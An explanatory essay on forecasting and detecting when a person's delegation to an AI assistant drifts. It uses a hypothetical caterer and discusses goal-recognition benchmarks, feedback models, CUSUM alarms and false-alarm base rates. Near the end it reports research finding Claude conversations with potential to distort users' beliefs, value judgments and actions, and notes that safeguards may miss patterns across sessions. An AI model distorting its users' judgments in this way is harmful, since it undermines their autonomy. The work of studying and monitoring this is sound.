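Language models could supply the parts of the calculation that used to need a specialist. In *AutoToM* (2025), a model proposes possible goals and beliefs and estimates the likelihoods, and a Bayesian procedure combines them. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a similar design to infer which restaurants an agent prefers when some may be closed, and compares the results with an exact Bayesian calculation. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot system uses a model to predict what a person would do under each candidate goal, then checks the predictions against what the person did. Dana's assistant could use the same design, with drift and a busy season among the candidate explanations.

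Models are less reliable when they have to do the whole job themselves. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with the landmark method on standard puzzles, such as stacking blocks or routing trucks. The puzzles had about fourteen candidate goals on average, and a model was correct if the true goal was among those it ranked joint highest.

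| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | 100% seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark method | 44.8% | 69.0% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 76.7% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 45.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 36.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did best. Its early lead is partly due to the scoring, since it named 4.9 goals on average after seeing a tenth of the actions, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o did no better with the whole plan than with a tenth of it. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of which goals are likely and failed to use the evidence. An assistant with this weakness would give the same answer about Dana in the sixth month as in the first. The researchers also found that the models were overconfident after seeing few actions and neglected goals in the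 middle of the list.

Today's leading models are stronger than any of these, and each model tested had to give its scores before its reasoning, which may have made some of them perform worse. A more serious limitation for Dana's case is that every puzzle had a true goal, which was always on the list, so the test could not show whether a model would recognise a run with no goal.

Tests on real activity come closer, but over short periods. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, built a benchmark from the phone use of 90 people over two months, expanded with simulated data. Training on it improved models' accuracy at identifying intentions by 32 percentage points and at predicting the next one by about 10. But the benchmark defines an intention as the purpose of a stretch of actions within one session, such as ordering a coffee. A model could identify the immediate purpose of every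 request Dana makes without recognizing anything about the run as a whole.

The most ambitious attempt is Tempo, a system from Stanford that infers long-term goals from screenshots. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), 14 people used it for a week and then rated 80% of the goals it had inferred as accurate. One participant asked how the system could have known their sense of purpose. But people may be generous towards a flattering description of their lives, and the errors were the kind that would matter here. Tempo sometimes combined unrelated activities because they happened around the same time. One participant had to point out that they were not changing career to become a software engineer, and another thought the system had overinterpreted mundane actions because of what they had told it about themselves at the start.

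Tempo assigns each activity to an existing long-term goal or proposes a new one, so it is biased towards finding purposes, just like a recogniser with only goals on its list. Sapkota and colleagues accept that the same action can serve many goals and that more data or better models can't always determine which one a user has, so they let users edit the results.

A proper test of Dana's assistant would need months-long records of delegation, including some of delegation that the principals never planned. Records that long are scarce even for simpler purposes. *FC-MIR* (2025), which recognises what people are doing on their phones and suggests what to do next, had no long-term records from real users to test its suggestions on.

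## Forecasting where a run of delegation ends

One step in delegation predicts another only if something makes the next one more likely. Suppose the assistant knows that Dana's delegation share has risen from 10% to 30% in six months and has good reason to think she didn't plan it. The assistant can't forecast her next step from that alone, because she may have handed over the choice of suppliers when her wholesaler closed, and pricing when a wedding fair brought in forty enquiries at once. Those two steps would be unrelated, and neither would be a reason to expect a third.

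### How one step can lead to another

Legal writers have long debated this as the slippery slope. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines it as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make one you oppose. His main example is whether a law requiring gun registration could lead to confiscation. It could do so in several different ways, most of which have a counterpart in Dana's office.

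| Mechanism | Guns | Dana's office |
|---|---|---|
| The first step makes the next one cheaper | The government knows which homes to search | The cost sheets Dana shared for supplier choices also serve for pricing |
| It triggers another rule | The register may give police legal grounds for a search | An approval setting she turned off for invoices also covers quotes |
| It changes attitudes | People come to see owning a gun as a privilege | Dana comes to see choosing as the assistant's job |
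| Each step seems too small to matter | Busy voters ignore a minor requirement | No single request seems worth a second thought |
| It shifts power | Fewer people own guns, so fewer vote to protect them | The bookkeeper leaves, and nobody remains to argue for doing the accounts by hand |

The forecast depends on why Dana keeps delegating. If delegating has become easier, the next job she hands over should use the same cost sheets, but if her attitude has changed, it could be almost anything.

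In the gun case, Volokh finds only the cheaper searches and the legal grounds fairly plausible. He also notes that a first step can make the second less likely, for instance by rousing gun owners to organise. Similarly, one unreliable supplier might discourage Dana from delegating more, or she might use the hours she saves on invoices to do the pricing herself.

Even when the whole history is known, it is hard to show that one step caused another. Confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but Volokh concedes that no one can be sure registration helped cause it. His analysis is also about later decisions by other people. He sets aside the case of someone who fears their own future choices, which is closer to Dana's, though he thinks some of the framework might apply to it.

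Volokh wants to know whether to oppose the first step, so he has to ask whether it would cause the second. A forecaster only needs the first step to predict the second, and a shared cause is enough for that. A staff shortage, for example, could lead Dana to hand over suppliers and then prices. The first handover would predict the second without causing it, and the prediction would stop working as soon as she hired someone.

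Some experimental evidence suggests a link between steps. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. On each of 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted the assistant's output or did the work alone. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy separately for each kind of task, but participants carried their opinion of it from one task to the next. When their estimate of its accuracy at the end of a task was 10 points higher, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. People with higher estimates delegated more.

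This link is real but fairly weak. If the same fraction carried over at every switch, a gain of 10 points in one task would add only about 1 to 1.6 points two tasks later, so something else, such as further good results, would have to keep the run going. Participants also revised their estimates at only about half the rate Bayes' rule prescribes. If Dana is equally slow, she may go on delegating more for some time after the assistant stops improving.

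### Extending the line

The simplest forecast extends the trend in past figures, but several curves can fit a short record about equally well. Each curve in this table starts at 10% in the first month and reaches 30% in the sixth.

| Shape of the curve | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 35% | 22% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Straight line | 18% | 30% | 34% | 78% |
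| S-shaped, levelling off at 100% | 16% | 30% | 36% | 92% |

During the first six months, the curves stay within six percentage points of each other. If Dana has 100 decisions a month, chance differences in which jobs come up could easily move her share by four points either way, so the record would give little reason to prefer one curve over another. By month 18, the highest and lowest forecasts are 57 points apart. The straight line can't continue indefinitely, because it passes 100% in month 24.

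The method works well enough for forecasting the next month. The three forecasts for month 7 differ by only five points, so an assistant that predicted a small rise would be close under any of them.

### Using the record of similar people

Another approach, which requires no theory of why firms delegate, is to look at what happened to other people in Dana's position. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. If 200 small firms had gone from 10% to 30% in six months, and 50 of them were above 60% a year later, 25% would be a sensible first estimate of Dana's chance of doing the same.

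The forecast requires choosing a group to compare Dana with. She is a caterer, an owner who manages her own firm, and someone who has recently handed over pricing, and the rate may differ among these groups. A narrower group resembles her more but contains fewer firms. If the record includes eight caterers and two of them passed 60%, the rate is still 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 65%. With all 200 firms, it runs from about 19% to 32%.

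The usage studies described earlier don't contain a record of this kind. The nearest thing is a curve that plots behaviour against experience, and such curves are easy to misread. Among Claude Code users, for example, auto-approval rises from roughly 20% of sessions for newer users to over 40% by 750 sessions. This doesn't show that a new user who starts at 20% will reach 40%, because the later figure includes only people who kept using the tool.

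Suppose 1,000 people start using a tool, and 200 always let it act without approval while 800 never do. People who dislike approving every step may enjoy the tool more and stay longer. If 80 of the 200 and 120 of the 800 last for 750 sessions, the share who skip approval rises from 20% to 40%. That matches the increase in the study, although no one's habits have changed.

This doesn't show that departures explain Anthropic's curve. Some users probably did change, and the curve doesn't separate the effect of their changing from the effect of others leaving. The most experienced users may also have started earlier, with different models and for different reasons. To build a usable reference class, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session and find out what those who left did afterwards.

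### A model of why delegation grows

The remaining method is to work out what drives the run and calculate from that where it leads. Unlike the other two, it can predict a change in direction that has not yet appeared in Dana's record or anyone else's.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models delegation as a feedback loop. People delegate more when AI does better than they do. They then get less practice and fall further behind the AI, which gives them a reason to delegate still more.

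The model covers one class of similar tasks, such as pricing menus, and tracks a person's skill and delegation share over time. Skill, θ, measures how well the person does the tasks unaided, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the level skill falls to without practice. The delegation share, *p*, is here the fraction of those tasks that the person gives to AI. The AI's skill, θₐ, is on the same scale as the person's. Loss measures how far results fall short. Someone with skill θ has an average loss of (1 − θ)², which is 0.25 at a skill of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.9.

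Two equations give the rates at which skill and delegation change:

dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − θ) represents learning, which is larger when the person still does much of the work and has much left to learn. The term Δ*p*θ represents forgetting, which is larger when they delegate a lot and have a lot of skill to lose. The constant Δ sets how fast they forget.

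In the delegation equation, the delegated share rises when the AI's loss is lower than the person's and falls when it is higher. The constant κ sets how quickly the person responds to the difference. The factors θ(1 − θ) and *p*(1 − *p*) slow the changes near 0 and 1, which keeps θ and *p* between those limits.

If the delegation share *p* never changed, skill would settle at a single level for each share, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*). A small difference in the share would then make only a small difference to skill. With Δ at 2, someone who always delegated 30% of the tasks would end with a skill of 0.54, and someone who always delegated 37% would end with 0.46.

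Once the share responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. In one, the person does everything and reaches full skill (θ = 1, *p* = 0). In the other, they delegate everything and their skill sinks to the bottom of the scale (θ = 0, *p* = 1). Between these outcomes lies a saddle, a state that stays the same if nothing disturbs it but that almost any small push will upset. A ball balanced at the top of a mountain pass is in a similar position, because a nudge to either side sends it down into one valley or the other. The saddle is at

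θ = θₐ, *p* = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ)

The separatrix, the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes, is a curve through the saddle. Anyone who starts above it, with a higher delegation share, ends up delegating everything, while anyone who starts below it ends up delegating nothing. The curve slopes upwards, so a less skilled person crosses it at a lower delegation share.

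### Two caterers near the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi draw most of their figures with an AI skill of 0.5, κ = 3 and Δ = 2. The saddle is then at θ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

Suppose Dana and another caterer, Eli, both behave exactly as the model describes. At time 0 each has a skill of 0.5, but Dana delegates 30% of her pricing and Eli delegates 37%. Both are as good as the AI, so the delegation equation gives zero and neither share is changing at that moment. But Dana still does enough pricing for her skill to rise by 0.0125 per unit of time, while Eli's falls by 0.014. Solving the equations numerically gives the paths below. The model's unit of time could stand for weeks or years.

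| Time | Dana's skill | Dana's share | Eli's skill | Eli's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

Dana eventually stops delegating her pricing decisions, and Eli ends up delegating all pricing decisions. Just before time 0, however, Dana's delegated share was rising and Eli's was falling. A forecaster who only extended these trends would have been wrong about both and would have worried about Dana instead of Eli.

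### What the forecast would have to measure

The two caterers are hard to tell apart at time 0. If we treat each task as an independent draw, an estimate of *p* from *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is a little under 0.05 for 100 tasks. Each caterer's *p* is only 0.03 to 0.04 from the boundary, so an estimate from 100 tasks would put each of them on the wrong side more than a fifth of the time. Reducing that to one time in twenty takes about 500 tasks, even if the forecaster knows the caterers' skill exactly.

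At 100 pricing jobs a month, 500 tasks take five months, and both shares may have moved by then. Waiting makes the forecast easier, because by time 4 the shares are 0.25 and 0.44, and 100 tasks would usually be enough to tell the caterers apart. But by then, much of the change the forecast was meant to predict has started.

Dana and Eli are a deliberately hard case. Someone with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 60% of the work is far above the boundary, and 50 tasks would be enough to show that. So if the model were right, rough measurements could sort many people correctly, and only those near the boundary would need precise ones.

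In practice, the forecaster doesn't know anyone's skill exactly. Near the saddle, the separatrix rises by about 0.96 in *p* for each unit of θ. An error of 0.03 in skill therefore matters about as much as the same error in the delegation share, so the forecaster has to measure both precisely.

Skill is the much harder of the two for an assistant to measure, because θ describes how well Dana works without AI, which the assistant rarely sees. The assistant can infer little about what she could have done alone from a polished quote it helped her produce.

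The work she still does herself may not be a fair sample of her skill either. Suppose she keeps the difficult wedding menus and delegates the routine lunches. If her average loss on those wedding menus is 0.36, her skill will appear to be 0.4, even if it is 0.5 across all menus. At a skill of 0.4, a share of 30% is above the boundary, so the forecast changes from no delegation to full delegation.

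Huang and Vishnoi recognise this problem and recommend estimating skill from randomly chosen tasks that the person does without AI. Dana might price every tenth menu alone, whichever menu it happened to be. She would also need a way to score the results. In their model, an outside evaluator such as a teacher or a benchmark does this, but a caterer may not learn for months whether a price was too low.

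### When the AI improves

Huang and Vishnoi prove that increasing the AI's skill either lowers the separatrix or leaves it where it is. When the separatrix falls, more starting points lead to full delegation, so a small improvement in the AI can reverse a forecast. If the AI's skill rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the saddle moves to θ = 0.55 and *p* = 0.29. Because the separatrix slopes upwards, its height at Dana's skill of 0.5 can't be more than 0.29. Her share of 0.30 is now above it, so she is heading for full delegation even though she hasn't changed anything.

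A year-long forecast therefore also requires predicting the next few AI models, which Dana's record can't help with. Huang and Vishnoi examine a version in which the AI improves steadily. In that version, some people who start on the safe side of the boundary end up on the other side because the boundary moves past them.

In another version of the model, the person responds to the skill they think the AI has. Overestimating that skill enlarges the region that leads to full delegation, and underestimating it shrinks the region. This fits the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, whose participants based their choices mainly on beliefs they had partly carried over from other tasks. A forecaster would therefore need to know Dana's opinion of the assistant as well as its performance.

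### How far to trust the model

No one has calibrated this model on people. Huang and Vishnoi present it as a guide to the kinds of behaviour that feedback can produce. They explain how to estimate its constants from records of repeated tasks, but illustrate the procedure with invented data.

In that illustration, a person handles 50 tasks in each of four periods and delegates 20%, 24%, 30% and then 38% of them. Their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the AI's skill is 0.8. The fitted constants put the saddle at a delegation share of about 0.10, well below the person's starting share, so the forecast is full delegation. With real data, the fit would be unreliable because the estimate of κ depends on differences between shares, and the standard error of the first difference would be about 0.08, twice the difference itself.

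The main result is more robust than the constants. Huang and Vishnoi still found the two outcomes and the boundary between them when they tried other loss functions, several skills at once, an AI that is better at some tasks than others, and people who learn from the AI's work. When they added random noise to how people adjust their delegation, the simulated paths still split sharply near the original boundary. The split therefore doesn't depend on one choice of equation, though these tests can't show that real people split this way.

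Huang and Vishnoi cite studies in which people did better at writing, programming or mathematics with AI, then remembered less or performed worse without it. These studies support the part of the model about lost practice. To support the rest, researchers would have to estimate people's positions early on and find that those on opposite sides of the fitted boundary later moved apart. If early position did not predict later skill, that would be evidence against the model.

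The two extreme outcomes also seem implausible for some kinds of work. In the model, a highly skilled person stops delegating altogether, but Dana might be excellent at invoices and still be glad never to write another. Huang and Vishnoi allow the loss to include time and effort, which helps a little. The model also covers only one class of tasks, so it makes more sense to apply it to her pricing than to her whole office. Forecasting her overall delegation share would take several times as much data, because each class would need its own measurements of skill and delegation.

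### Adding supervision to the model

A delegation share leaves out half of a trajectory, since it doesn't show how closely the person checks the results. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, proposes a model that includes checking. At any time, a person follows one of five strategies:

- reflective augmentation, in which they use the AI's output as material to argue with and accept a conclusion only after working through the reasons;
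- collaborative synthesis, in which they and the AI develop a result together over several rounds;
- supervisory verification, in which the AI produces the work and the person audits it before use;
- selective offloading, in which they choose among the other strategies according to what is at stake;
- instrumental delegation, in which they accept the output by default with little or no checking.

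People change strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, how noticeable its errors are, how much effort checking takes, and their own history and disposition. In symbols, the next strategy *s*ₜ₊₁ is drawn from a probability distribution *T*(· | *s*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *h*ₜ, ω), where *s*ₜ is the current strategy, *z*ₜ combines trust, how noticeable errors are and the effort of checking, *h*ₜ is the person's history, and ω is their disposition.

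Hila describes three end states that seem plausible. People who mainly want to understand things tend to delegate more as their trust grows, then pull back when they notice errors. Cautious people settle into checking whatever matters most. People who mainly want output settle into "throughput lock-in", in which they accept nearly everything. Fluent answers give them little reason to look for mistakes, so they find them late or not at all.

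The two models lead to different forecasts for the same person. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, Dana could end at either extreme depending on where she starts, so the forecaster should measure her skill and delegation share. In Hila's model, much depends on what sort of user she is, so the forecaster should find out what she wants from the assistant and how she reacts to mistakes. Hila's end states are also easier to leave, since a run of visible errors can lead someone to change strategy.

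Hila's account is closer to ordinary experience, and it allows a person to settle somewhere between doing everything and delegating everything. But it can't yet produce a numerical forecast. Hila doesn't specify the probabilities in *T* or estimate them from data, and the three end states are informed guesses about types of user.

Hila also includes the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe for whole societies. If rival caterers start sending quotes within a minute, Dana may hand over her pricing regardless of her skill or disposition. The cause would lie outside her history, so the assistant could not foresee it even from a complete record of her requests.

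### How predictable individuals are

Social scientists have tested how well anyone can predict what becomes of a particular person. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

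One of the outcomes was a child's average school grade at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected between birth and age 9, and the actual grades of 2,121 children to learn from. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best model reached an R² of 0.19 on children it hadn't seen. An R² of 0 means doing no better than predicting the average grade for every child, and 1 means perfect prediction. At 0.19, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than it would be if the model always predicted the average.

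To find out why, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences among people who look identical in the data. Even a forecaster who knew the average outcome for such people could not predict how each person would differ from it. Learning error comes from estimating that average wrongly, usually because the data contain too few similar cases.

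One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. During the term in question, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded any of it. For Dana, the equivalent might be a cook resigning, a daughter joining the business, or the assistant's price doubling. A forecast could also change the outcome if Dana heard it and changed her plans.

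More data may not solve the problem. Records of more principals would reduce learning error but would not change irreducible error. More detail about each principal would reduce irreducible error but make the averages harder to learn, because fewer people would match on every detail. For example, an assistant that knew everything about Dana's office would have few other offices to compare it with.

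Grades six years ahead are admittedly harder to predict than delegation next month. Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to work better over very short periods, such as a day, or when an earlier value of the outcome is a good guide to the later one. Both conditions make it easier to forecast Dana's next few requests. Her delegation share this month is probably a good guide to next month's, but a much weaker guide to her share in two years.

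Recent research on predicting computer users' next actions covers the short end of this range. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) defines the task as predicting a person's next action from their past screenshots, keystrokes and clicks. Its dataset covers a month of phone use by 20 people, with more than 360,000 actions in 1,800 hours of screen time. That is about one action every 18 seconds, so most of the predictions concern the next few moments.

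Such a system also gets a lot of feedback, because each person supplied about 18,000 actions in a month and each action can be used to check a prediction. Dana's run of delegation has only one destination, which she may not reach for years. To test forecasts of destinations as often, researchers would need thousands of principals whose runs had already settled, with records that began before anyone knew where those runs would end.

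## False alarms and missed trends

Even an uncertain forecast may be worth mentioning to Dana if enough is at stake, so someone has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning. A false alarm is a warning about a harmful trajectory when there is none, and a missed trend is a real one that gets no warning. Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces missed trends but increases false alarms.

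### Why most warnings could be wrong

In an invented example, 1,000 principals use an assistant, and 20 of them (2%) are on a course they would reject if they saw all of it. A detector catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. It gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of the warnings are right. Still, a flag raises the estimated chance that a principal is on such a course from 2% to about 14%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to below 0.5%.

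The 2% is the base rate, the share of the whole group that has the problem. If it were 20%, two-thirds of the same detector's warnings would be right. If a developer tested the detector on equal numbers of affected and unaffected principals, 89% of its warnings would be right, but that figure would fall sharply in ordinary use. Nobody knows the real base rate for delegation.

This problem has already come up in medicine, in forecasts of suicide and self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of such forecasts. Depending on the outcome and study design, the algorithms correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the people who came to no harm and identified 45% to 82% of those who did. But only 6% to 17% of the people they classed as high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. The researchers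 also calculated how often a high-risk label would be right if it were ten times as likely for someone who later came to harm as for someone who didn't. It would be right 17% of the time in a group where 2% come to harm, but 0.1% of the time in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. They concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment.

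Some apparent false alarms may be early warnings that later prove correct. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, report evidence from Norwegian adolescents that people wrongly flagged by a model can be at higher risk later. Likewise, a detector might flag a principal whose delegation hasn't yet gone far enough for them to object. But anyone can defend a bad detector by calling its false alarms early, so warnings need a follow-up date. Any that haven't come true by then count as false.

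### Twelve chances to be wrong

A detector that runs every month can be wrong about each person twelve times a year. If the errors are independent, an unaffected principal has a 28% chance (0.9^12) of getting through the year without a flag, so about 72% of unaffected principals get at least one false alarm. In the example, that is about 703 people, compared with at most 20 who have the problem.

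False alarms also accumulate in breast cancer screening. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) covered about 900,000 American women. In that study, 8.2% of annual digital mammograms led to a recall for further tests when there was no cancer. Over ten years of annual screening, the chance of at least one such recall was 56.3%. If the errors had been independent, it would have been 57.5%. Screening every two years lowered the chance to 38.1%, but less frequent checks can also find a real problem later.

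Errors about delegation may be correlated from month to month. If the detector misclassifies seasonal businesses as drifting, it could flag the same 98 people every month. Then 10% of unaffected principals would each get twelve false alarms a year, and the rest would get none.

An obvious remedy is to wait for two flags in a row. If errors were independent, the false alarm rate for each pair of checks would fall from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%, so about 57% of warnings would be right. But if the detector makes the same mistake about the same people every month, the second check only delays the warning by a month.

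### A rule that never fires

The opposite error, a missed trend, is easy to produce with Dana's monthly record of 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30 requests. Suppose the assistant warns her whenever a month exceeds the previous one by more than 5 requests. Each increase is 4, so she never gets a warning. If the trend continued, she would make 102 requests in the 24th month, still without a warning.

The rule also produces false alarms. Suppose another principal's requests arrive at random around a steady average of ten a month. Chance alone would make one month exceed the last by more than 5 about once every nine months, and each time this would trigger a false alarm. Yet the rule would never trigger a warning for Dana. Both problems arise because it compares each month only with the one before.

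The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the earlier evidence. E. S. Page published it in 1954, and factories used it to notice when a process had slipped slightly. It needs a baseline (the normal count), an allowance (how far above normal a month may be before it counts as evidence) and a threshold. Each month, one takes the previous running total, adds the new count, and subtracts the baseline and the allowance. If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero:

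*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − baseline − allowance)

Here *x*ₜ is the number of requests in month *t*, and *S*ₜ is the running total. With a baseline of 10, an allowance of 2 and a threshold of 10, Dana's record gives this:

| Month | Requests | Requests minus 12 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 22 | 10 | 18 |
| 5 | 26 | 14 | 32 |
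| 6 | 30 | 18 | 50 |

The total passes 10 in the fourth month, so the test fires then, even if no single month looks alarming. The allowance keeps small excesses from adding up, and resetting at zero stops a long quiet period from hiding a later rise.

The test detects that Dana is making more requests than at baseline, but this doesn't mean her delegation share has risen. The test also needs counts recorded at the time, like the monthly tally, because forgetting creates a false trend.

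### Delay against false alarms

With a higher threshold, false alarms are rarer but real changes take longer to detect. The table shows the results of applying three thresholds to Dana's record and to that of the principal with a steady average of ten requests.

| Threshold | Fires on Dana's record | Average wait for a false alarm with steady use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Month 3 | About 3 years |
| 10 | Month 4 | About 19 years |
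| 20 | Month 5 | More than 600 years |

Raising the threshold adds only one month of delay in Dana's case because the rise is steep. The centuries between false alarms in the last column are calculated as if requests arrive independently, but real requests come in clusters, since one wedding can generate six. If clustering tripled the variance of the monthly counts, the average wait for a false alarm at a threshold of 10 would fall from 19 years to roughly two. Even with a 19-year average wait, a provider that runs the test on a million steady principals would get more than 4,000 false alarms a month.

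The trade-off is much harder for smaller changes. In a comparison by JMP, a maker of statistical software, the CUSUM took about 10 samples on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, the typical size of random variation. A chart that judged each sample separately took 44 and gave false alarms slightly more often. For a shift half as large, the CUSUM took 38 samples, which is more than three years at one sample a month. Dana may have changed assistants by then. For very large jumps, the simpler chart was slightly faster.

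Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, used a version of the test on records from a Bristol maternity unit to look for a rise in the proportion of newborns with low Apgar scores, which indicate poor condition just after birth. For first-time mothers, their chosen limit would give a false signal after 1,730 births on average and detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score after 710. Raising the limit by half would increase those figures to 4,420 and 1,300. They kept the lower limit, arguing that health care should favour sensitivity. When they applied the test to births in 2005, it signalled at the 755th and the 1,387th. The rate of low scores that year was 0.81%, compared with 0.60% in the baseline years.

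That baseline came from four years of births, but Dana's comes from one month. If that month was unusually quiet, normal use later would look like a rise.

### Seasons, deadlines and illness

A detector can correctly detect a rise in requests and still give a false alarm about where delegation is heading. Suppose Dana has been making 10 requests a month, then falls ill and makes 20 a month for two months. The detector's running total rises to 8 and then 16, which triggers an alarm. After she recovers, the total falls by only 2 a month, so it stays above the threshold for two more months unless someone resets it.

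Deadlines have the same effect on whole groups. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that students' questions rose as the semester went on, usually peaked before midterm and final exams, dropped during the autumn break and then recovered. In an operating systems course, students asked few questions for most of the semester, then more than 600 at the peak before exams. Anyone who saw only the data from the weeks before an exam would see rapidly growing reliance.

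Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier removes much of the seasonal effect, but it takes more than a year of records, and both the assistant and the business may have changed by then. The baseline could instead rise and fall with Dana's bookings. Sibanda and Sibanda tried a similar adjustment for differences between mothers, found that their model fitted poorly, and ran separate tests for first-time and other mothers instead. Dana's assistant could also test invoices, suppliers and prices separately, but each test would have less data, and there would be three chances of a false alarm every month.

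Investigating an alarm doesn't always settle whether it was right. Since 2007, a system at Imperial College London has run monthly tests of this kind on death rates in English hospitals. According to *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018), it covers 122 types of diagnosis and procedure and sets the chance of a false alarm for each at 0.1% over twelve months. Across about 150 hospital trusts, that allows some 18 false alarms a year, and the system has generated about 90 alerts a year. A later analysis, *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, also estimates that chance alone could explain one alert in five.

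The regulator followed up 154 of the alerts. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of those cases and thought that failings might have affected patients in 25%. In 14%, the only problem was how staff had coded the records, and in 11%, nothing needed improving. The 69% is not the proportion of alerts that were right, because a close review of almost any hospital might find something to improve, and Cecil and colleagues had no comparison group without alerts. Similarly, if a warning made Dana review six months of requests, she would probably find a decision she wished she had made herself, even if the warning was due to chance.

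An improvement after an alarm can also mislead, because unusually bad months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whether or not anyone acts. In the later analysis, the relative risk of death fell by 38% in the month after an alert, although the warning letter typically took 15 weeks to go out. If Dana's requests fell after a warning, the warning might not be the reason.

### What single conversations can show

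Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, in the largest attempt so far to detect a related harm in real use. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

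According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. The last category is the closest to Dana's case because it covers users who hand over many value-laden decisions. Mild cases of each kind were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

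If 1 in 6,000 conversations is severe for distorted actions, and the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, it would produce about six false cases for every true one. It could make errors this often even with ratings within one level of a human's. Sharma and colleagues say their results show broad patterns and are not precise measurements. Such results are good enough for comparing topics, but they are a weak basis for warning an individual.

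User ratings would not have worked as an alarm. Among the conversations users submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on distorted value judgments or sent messages that weren't really theirs, and some of them said they regretted it. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings. A provider that waited for complaints would hear from the first group only after they had acted, and might never hear from the users with false beliefs.

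The ratings describe conversations, so they don't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 600 conversations a year. If 1 in 6,000 conversations is a severe case, about one person in ten could have a single severe conversation that year. Or one person in 600 could have all of them, at a rate of one in every ten conversations. The first pattern might be isolated bad days, while the second looks much more like a course. Sharma and colleagues couldn't link one person's conversations, so their data fit both patterns. They call for research across sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

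As with auto-approval in Claude Code, a rising rate among all users doesn't show that individuals are changing. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, and of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Overall use of these assistants changed considerably, but most individuals changed little. In Bing Copilot, the trend came mainly from new users, who arrived with different habits. If the rise in Sharma and colleagues' feedback data has the same cause, warning long-standing users that their habits were getting worse would be wrong for most of them.

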